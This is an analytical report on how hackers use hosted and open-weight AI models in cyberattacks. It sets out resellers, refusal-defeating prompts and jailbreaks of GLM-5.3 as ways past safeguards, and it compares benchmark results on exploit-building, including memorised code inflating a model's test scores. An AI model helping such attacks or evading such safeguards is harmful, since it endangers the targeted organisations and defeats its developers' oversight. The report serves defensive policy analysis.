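The most common uses were preparatory, and an open model could have handled many of them. Few accounts used Claude for adaptive work inside a victim's network, where hosted agents were most likely to have an advantage over open models.

This changed a little during the year. In the second six months, work on developing malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%, while searching a victim's network for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Hackers may have started using open models for simple jobs and Claude for harder ones. Better detection or a change in which hackers Anthropic caught could also have produced this pattern, and Guru and colleagues do not test these explanations against one another.

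### The models inside criminal chatbots

Criminals who don't want to set up a model can pay for a chatbot advertised as unrestricted. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 and reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the same name and found that one ran on Grok, xAI's hosted model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

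The sellers had added instructions and a payment page to existing models rather than building their own. xAI can therefore shut down the product that runs on Grok, but Mistral cannot shut down one that runs on a private copy of Mixtral.

Better open models also threaten the sellers' business. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware gangs at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers who used to buy malicious chatbots, stolen access keys and prompts for defeating refusals can now build their own versions with GLM-5.2. Attackers who lack the hardware or patience for this will probably keep buying, as they do with the modified models that 10a Labs found on sale for cents.

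### Why Chinese hackers chose DeepSeek

The most direct evidence of which models offenders choose comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company that tracks hackers linked to the Chinese state. In August 2026 it told Bloomberg that these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and to write advanced malware. According to Bloomberg's story, republished by Deccan Chronicle as *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used, but DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform well and users can customise them.

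*Esta IA es la favorita de los hackers para realizar ciberataques* (Miranda, 2026) describes four of the groups. One, which TeamT5 calls Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write attack code. Huapi used AI against a Taiwanese company's email system. Teleboyi collected more than 1,000 internet addresses and mapped a target company's domains. Slime22 added Claude Code for work against a Taiwanese technology company.

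The doubling does not prove that AI caused the extra attacks. TeamT5 compared the same groups before and after they adopted AI, and the groups may also have received more staff or more government orders. Still, they were using AI for reconnaissance and coding, and speeding up that work would let a group attack more targets without adding staff.

TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said the groups preferred DeepSeek because it was fairly capable, had weak safeguards and cost little. He said hackers also want Western models, but getting around their restrictions takes considerably more effort. According to a Thai summary of the Bloomberg story by the news site RYT9 (2026), the groups preferred DeepSeek to Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3, also a Chinese open-weight model, because DeepSeek was cheaper and had looser safeguards.

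Anyone can remove the refusals from either model, so a group willing to do that would have little reason to care which one refused less. If Li is right about the motive, these hackers mostly used models roughly as published. Even professional spies seem to prefer picking a permissive model to modifying a strict one. Refusals can therefore influence which model hackers use, but here the groups chose one that refused less and was good enough, and they continued their attacks.

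It is unclear from these accounts whether they ran private copies of DeepSeek's models or used its hosted service. A group working for the Chinese state probably has less to fear from a Chinese company's logs than from an American company's.

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whom Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, traced to the city of Zhuhai. The hacker connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent and directed it through Telegram. The setup also included four other Chinese models, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. The hacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex only a little, which Unit 42 interpreted as trying out different tools to find a preferred set.

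The results were modest. The agent surveyed ten families of software, looked up published attacks and chose targets by itself. Miranda reports that it settled on a product with more than 25,000 installations exposed in China, sampled some and found three that were vulnerable. All three required a login, and the agent could not get into any of them. The hacker did better by hand, stealing data through one known flaw and running commands through another, but did not gain full control of any intended target.

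The espionage group had already automated most of an intrusion with Claude in 2025, so Miranda's conclusion that hackers cannot yet get AI to automate attacks is too strong. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, describes a more recent example. In early July 2026, up to eight agents attacked Taiwan's government over four days. They mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream, which investigated the attack, could not determine which model the agents ran on. The attackers had to get past the model's safeguards, so it was probably not a copy with its refusals fully removed. It could have been a hosted model or an open-weight model as published.

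### Resold access to hosted models

A hacker can use a hosted model without opening an account by buying access from a reseller. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, mentioned this route on 24 November 2026, when it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about attackers' use of agent software that security teams designed to test their own defences. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

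The agency found little that was technically new. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacks. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, at least for now. The agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

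Resellers defeat only some of a hosted model's safeguards. A reseller holds accounts with the developer and passes on its customers' requests, so the developer sees the requests but not who sent them. This defeats identity checks and location blocks, and if the developer bans the reseller's account, the reseller can replace it. But every request still reaches the developer's servers, where the model can refuse it and a classifier can block it, so customers still need a way past the refusals.

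This market is well established in China. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes a grey market of go-betweens called "transfer stations", which get around American developers' geographic restrictions and make requests hard to trace. The agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of using these go-betweens to copy American models, not to hack, but the same service would hide a hacker's requests equally well.

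TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that resellers may encrypt traffic poorly, keep customers' data, or supply a different model from the one they advertise. A hacker who uses a reseller to avoid Anthropic's monitoring may leave the same record with the reseller. A customer who pays for Claude may also be using a cheap open model, which blurs the British agency's distinction between the two sources.

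### Do refusals cost these hackers anything?

If open models are good enough, it is odd that hackers still risk using hosted ones. Perhaps hosted models are better or easier to use, in which case refusals and bans deprive hackers of something valuable. Or hosted models may refuse so few requests that hackers have no reason to switch.

Criminals pay for stolen access keys and for prompts that defeat refusals, which is a sign that the barriers are real. They would have no reason to buy the prompts if hosted models simply complied. Li's remark about the extra effort that Western models require also supports this, and so does Slime22's willingness to make that effort when it already had DeepSeek, which suggests that Claude Code was worth the trouble.

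A campaign from June 2026 fits this explanation too. Researchers at Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code, attack scripts and the hackers' own logs. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the hackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro together to adapt existing attacks and make phishing pages. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan government system for citizens' complaints. The hackers would have had less reason to use both models if either one had met all their needs.

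Anthropic's own data suggest that Claude's refusals were a low barrier. The median banned account had used Claude for 16 different hacking techniques, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and the extortionist reached 17 organisations. The figures do not show how often Claude refused, but users who were refused every time would probably not have done this much.

The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. In 2025 hosted agents were good enough at long tasks that determined users worked around their refusals despite the inconvenience. Refusals probably averted little harm from skilled groups. These groups could correct a weaker model's mistakes, so H_o was close to H_c, and they were likely to switch if a hosted model became too awkward to use. Refusals mattered more for beginners who needed a reliable agent to carry out an intrusion, but most of that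 benefit depended on open agents being worse. GLM-5.2 and its successor have since removed much of that difference for routine attacks.

Hosted models have also become stricter. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that automatically block requests for help with activities such as ransomware or mass data theft. These safeguards should make Claude harder to misuse than it was for the 832 accounts, but they also give hackers more reason to move to an open model.

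### Private use that nobody counts

Like OpenAI's reports on propaganda, Anthropic's leave out anyone who used only a private model. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from those it had investigated and banned for hacking, because it had enough detail about them. When a hacker uses Claude and DeepSeek together, Anthropic sees only the work done through Claude.

Investigators usually learn about the use of open models in other ways, such as from logs that hackers leave on a server researchers can reach, as in Hong Kong, though more careful operators leave less evidence. TeamT5 and Dream both found that evidence from the victim's network often does not show which model the attackers used. Lee adds that Chinese model developers do not report criminal use, so even misuse on their own hosted services goes unseen.

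Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of hackers who use American hosted models, and the many incidents involving Claude do not show that hackers prefer it. The British agency's statement is less prone to this bias, because organisations in many sectors report incidents to the agency whatever model the attackers used. But the statement gives no figures for how many attackers use open models and how many buy resold access.

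## Finding software flaws and building exploits

Routine cybercrime reuses existing attacks. A new attack starts with a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its developers never intended. By the autumn of 2026, open-weight models had nearly caught up with the best hosted models at finding flaws. They were several months behind at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to take control of a program, and further behind at carrying out long attacks without human help.

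### From a flaw to an attack

Many flaws do nothing worse than crash a program, so finding one is not enough for an attack. The attacker must also design an exploit, which Epoch AI treats as a separate ability. To build one, the attacker first turns the flaw into a limited capability, such as reading off-limits memory, and then combines several such capabilities into full control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, could do both, and that this worried Anthropic more than anything else in its internal tests.

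An exploit usually gives access to only one machine, so the attacker still has to carry out the rest of the intrusion. Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can hack, argues in *CyScenarioBench* that tests made up of isolated tasks miss this, because each step of a real campaign depends on the ones before it. It adds that the best models now do so well on many older tests that the scores reveal little about real risk.

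Attackers don't always need to be able to both find flaws and build exploits. Someone with a stolen password can enter a network without an exploit, and someone who studies a newly published security fix can learn where the flaw is without having to search for it.

### Where open models stood in July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the most likely leaders among open models. It asked them to complete a set of short tasks and a long attack on a simulated company network.

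The 70 short tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes, and working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI chose them from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It rates each task's difficulty by the experience a person would need to complete it.

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security work | 18 |
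| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, hosted models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. However, eight expert tasks are too few to measure performance on the hardest work well.

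The simulated network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

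AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from the short tasks and the 7-month figure from the network. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

Open models were much cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro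 about 71 times for the cost of one Opus run, which helps when success is partly luck but not when the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

The study probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, because AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of them. The study's network has no security staff or defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company.

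More importantly, the lag only shows which older hosted model an open one has caught up with. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched hosted models from the previous November and February. Those models predate Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

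### How far ahead the best hosted models were

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, shows the size of that jump in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Like AISI, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. But it also compared GLM-5.2 with the strongest hosted models available at the time.

One of its tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share it achieves of 16 capabilities, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

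GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The gap was smaller on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%.

CAISI ran these tests with the hosted models' system-level safeguards switched off but their refusal training still in place, so the scores closely approximate the comparison that defines a substitute. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, as a well-equipped private user would.

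In a separate test of refusals, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for defeating refusals. But it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. Its training seems to make it refuse when a request states bad intent, and a request to build an exploit doesn't by itself show bad intent because security testers do the same work.

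*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still well short of the best hosted models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

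Four hosted models had already completed the network, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven runs out of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that one of them, a newer version of Mythos Preview, also completed a second network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. For an attacker who must break into a particular company, a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten is much better than one that succeeds once. The difference matters less to a criminal who will take any victim and can try many.

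### GLM-5.3 and the search for flaws

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, after a two-week delay for safety work. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's ability to hack "developed faster than we expected" during training. This was not purely an accident, because Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* points out that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

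GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its large gain in hacking ability came entirely from further training. Z.ai achieved this gain about two months after its previous release.

| Z.ai's results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (identifying and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
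| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which the model must build a working attack. The model card lists the Anthropic scores under Claude Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5, the same model without its cyber safeguards. If the card is right, the safeguards may have lowered the scores, in which case hosted models' lead in building exploits is larger than the table shows.

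On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.7 points in a single run of 1,507 tasks, a gap small enough to be chance. Even GLM-5.2 was only about 7 points behind. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* in July that tests by the security company Semgrep had also placed GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Claude at detecting flaws in targeted tasks.

CyberGym is an imperfect test of discovery because it uses known flaws. In *GLM-5.3*, the firm noze argues that the benchmark measures something other than finding vulnerabilities. To illustrate, noze cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which AI-generated inputs caused 759 crashes but manual checks confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Someone who uses a model, open or hosted, to look for new flaws must therefore expect to sort through many crashes to find them.

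Memorised code can also inflate test scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what someone has changed, but this doesn't help it find a real undiscovered flaw, which is in the original too. Irregular has seen hosted models do the same, so memorisation inflates both sides' scores and does not obviously favour the open model.

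Z.ai has also looked for flaws in real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines, and that some of the flaws were about 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity, whereas Axios counts more than 1,000 as critical or high. Under either description, GLM models can find flaws that programmers and their tools have missed for decades, so an attacker has little need of a hosted model to find them.

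### How new settings raised a score from 4% to 52%

Exploit-building is harder to measure. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that when Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, the model initially averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The institute checked the logs and found that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it had written in those tasks earned no points.

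The institute then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test. All three concerned how the software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model at the next turn. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The institute could not tell which changes raised the scores.

The table converts all published ExploitBench results for these models to percentages.

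| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Strongest hosted model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4 | – | – | 38.1 | 57.2 (Mythos Preview) |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24 | 32 | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, August | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 (Fable 5) |
| CAISI, September | – | – | about 61 | – | – |
| Japan, first settings | 17.5 | – | 3.8 | 32.6 | – |
| Japan, new settings | 21.0 | – | 52.1 | – | – |

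CAISI's September figure is the highest for GLM-5.3 partly because CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. The Japanese comparison with Opus 4.8 may favor GLM-5.3 because the institute retested only the GLM models with the new settings. But GLM-5.3 also clearly beat Opus 4.8 in Z.ai's test. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score in all of these results except the faulty first run.

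The kind of exploit matters more than the average. GLM-5.3 reached the most severe level in eight of the 41 tasks, and in seven of those it could run arbitrary code. Opus 4.8 reached that level once and GLM-5.2 never did. The test software checked that each exploit worked by running it. The 41 tasks cost about $679 in total at Z.ai's prices, or $16.57 each, and took 74.5 hours.

The Japanese institute warns against reading too much into this. The test runs V8 without the protective layers that surround it in a real browser, so controlling V8 does not give control of the computer. The model may also have seen analyses of these known flaws during training. The institute warns equally against trusting a low score, because attackers can change an open model's tools, information and settings as often as they like. For example, the institute's own first result of 3.8% would have suggested that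 GLM-5.3 was no threat if it had been published alone.

### Anthropic's comparison, and attacks on real browsers

At the end of September, Anthropic published its own exploit tests. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview, a model from April, in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, presented this as near parity. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the Mythos version that Anthropic was offering by August, according to Z.ai's own figures.

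Anthropic is a competitor and benefits if a free rival looks both capable and reckless, but its finding on capability does not depend on trusting Anthropic. Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. These two organisations have different interests, and their results show a similarly narrow gap.

The comparison with Claude's safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques for getting past safeguards and could have prepared Claude for them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. Irregular independently reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, so there is little doubt that its safeguards are weak.

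*Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This figure calls for some caution because it comes from a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder. If the figure is right, a model that needs far less hardware than the full GLM-5.3 can build such attacks too.

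Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on such fixes, and its *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have to click only once. Because the model started from the fixes, this shows skill at building exploits rather than at finding flaws. An attacker needs that skill during the days when a fix is public and most users are still unprotected.

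The Firefox exploits cost about 60 times as much as an average ExploitBench task, which suggests that a complete browser is much harder to exploit than V8 alone. A thousand dollars is still a small expense for a professional criminal.

### Attacks from start to finish

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could combine such skills to carry out a whole operation. Its 13 scenarios, based partly on real incidents, require a model to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once. It used access to one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts to extract the target data.

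GLM-5.3's result was the best that Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's earlier tests had found strong technical skills in other open models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did best on self-contained technical tasks, including three that required it to adapt when its initial approach failed. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes good results on similar tasks for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 is stronger than Kimi K3 and also easier to run privately, because it has just over a quarter as many parameters.

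Hosted models had improved faster over the same months. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, did not complete any scenario from start to finish, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. Later in the year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. AsiaOne notes that the tests of GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 were not identical, so their scores of 90% and 23% are only roughly comparable. The difference is still too large to dismiss, and it fits the results on AISI's simulated network, where the best hosted models finished most of their runs and Kimi K3 finished one in ten.

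"At least once" is also a generous standard, because it counts a scenario as completed even if the model failed every other attempt. Someone who has to supervise many failed attempts, notice what went wrong and start again needs some skill, and the failures may alert the victim.

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

In September, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models. Barry's October estimate, based on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, was six to seven months. Several differences in method could explain why the two estimates differ.

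The measured gap between open-weight and hosted models depends partly on which tasks are tested. Epoch's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, where hosted models lead. An index with more weight on finding flaws would show a smaller gap. AISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 also vary by task, putting it four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a simulated network.

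The choice of comparison model may matter even more, because Epoch AI calculates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April. If GLM-5.3 counts as equal to Mythos Preview, it was four to five months behind when its weights were released. If it falls just short, the closest hosted equivalent is an older model, perhaps from February, and the lag is six months or more. A difference of two or three points on a benchmark could therefore add two months to the estimate.

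The tools a model is given also affect its results, as the Japanese institute's two runs show. In a test by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own tools. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites this as evidence that tools can change the outcome. When one model has better tools than another, the difference in their scores partly reflects the tools.

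Time limits can shift the results in either direction. Z.ai's ExploitGym test limits time and adjusts the limit for each model's speed. GLM-5.3 is rated at 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 at 40, so GLM-5.3 can write almost three times as much before the deadline. Among the strongest models, extra time helped the hosted ones more. Raising the limit from two hours to six increased the number of tasks solved by 24% for GLM-5.3 and by 36% for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Short tests may therefore understate the advantage of hosted models for an attacker willing to let a model run all day.

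Which of these estimates is best depends on the attack. CAISI's estimate of four months is probably more accurate for someone who wants to exploit published flaws in common software. Six months or more is a better guess for long attacks that a model runs alone.

### What a hosted refusal still withholds

GLM-5.3 is a substitute for hosted models in finding software flaws. H_o is close to H_c, so a refusal mainly stops people who don't bother to switch. Switching is fairly easy, because dozens of companies host GLM-5.3 and it is unlikely to refuse to look for mistakes in code. Attackers who want privacy don't always have to buy hardware either. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers ran an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers.

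For building exploits, GLM-5.3 is a substitute for the hosted models of April 2026 but not for their successors. It solved 130 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while Claude Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol 293. Anyone with the weights could therefore do roughly half of what the best hosted models could, and the tasks out of reach probably include the harder targets. GLM-5.3 can be enough when a fix is already public, even for software as well protected as Firefox. Refusals and classifiers on the newest hosted models still deny useful help to an attacker who needs to break into a program that GLM-5.3 can't.

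Refusals by hosted models keep the most capability from attackers in long attacks that a model carries out alone. No open-weight model can substitute for GPT-6 Astra in these attacks, and beginners again lose the most by using a weaker model. Even if every hosted model refused all requests for help with attacks, an experienced team would still have an open-weight assistant about as good at building exploits as the one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April.

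## What a lead of several months is worth to defenders

Anthropic restricted access to its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by September anyone could download a model about as good at building exploits. The restriction may still have prevented harm, because it gave defenders almost five months to repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. AISI calls such an interval "preparation time". In early June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Z.ai published the weights of the comparable model, GLM-5.3, twelve weeks later.

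A lead can help defenders in two ways. While it lasts, refused attackers have to use weaker tools. The formula for harm averted already includes this benefit as the gap between H_c and H_o. After the lead ends, attackers have equal tools but may find fewer flaws to exploit, because defenders repaired some during the lead. Such repairs lower H_o itself, and the preparation-time argument depends on this second benefit.

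### From a discovery to an installed update

To fix a software flaw, someone first has to find it and confirm that it is real. The finder then reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write a fix, test it and release an update. Attackers can use the flaw until users install that update. So far, AI has sped up finding and confirming flaws far more than the later steps.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes its details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. Ninety days is most of the lead, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out 143 days later, on 28 August. A flaw discovered after 30 May could still have been unfixed and within its 90 days when attackers got the open model.

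Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix each serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. The programme began with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

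Firefox is the best public example of early access leading to repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, the hosted model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched in June. Some of the new flaws let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says such flaws are notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing and that AI analysis is far more comprehensive.

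In May Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like this to the public, but on 9 June it released one in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards and went only to vetted users (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This let ordinary programmers use the new model without giving attackers its help with exploits, but it left defenders who had not been vetted with less help than Glasswing's partners.

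Anthropic widened access for vetted defenders in October, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers and a test of them on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of realistic attacks. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for users outside the programme. They blocked 46 in the lowest tier, which is for work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malware. They blocked none in the middle tier, which is for people authorised to test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34. Defenders who needed to try an attack on their own network therefore had to get into at least the middle tier or use an open-weight model.

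### How many flaws defenders fixed before GLM-5.3

Anthropic said in October that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. It said the real number was probably at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. A verified flaw has been confirmed but not necessarily repaired, and there is no public total of the partners' repairs.

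A public count exists for the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has checked Anthropic's ledger of these flaws several times, including in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which came out eleven days after GLM-5.3's weights. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's November update. The table combines these counts with May figures from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance. Its second row includes flaws that maintainers have since fixed.

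| Open-source scanning | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

When the open model arrived, maintainers had fixed about 200 of these flaws, or about 9% of those reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes for the same period, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Both are small compared with the number of flaws found. In the following two months, the ledger gained 4,613 entries and only 15 fixes.

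In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were still within their 90 days, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to flaws Anthropic reported in the spring. The third has become more important. In October Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them.

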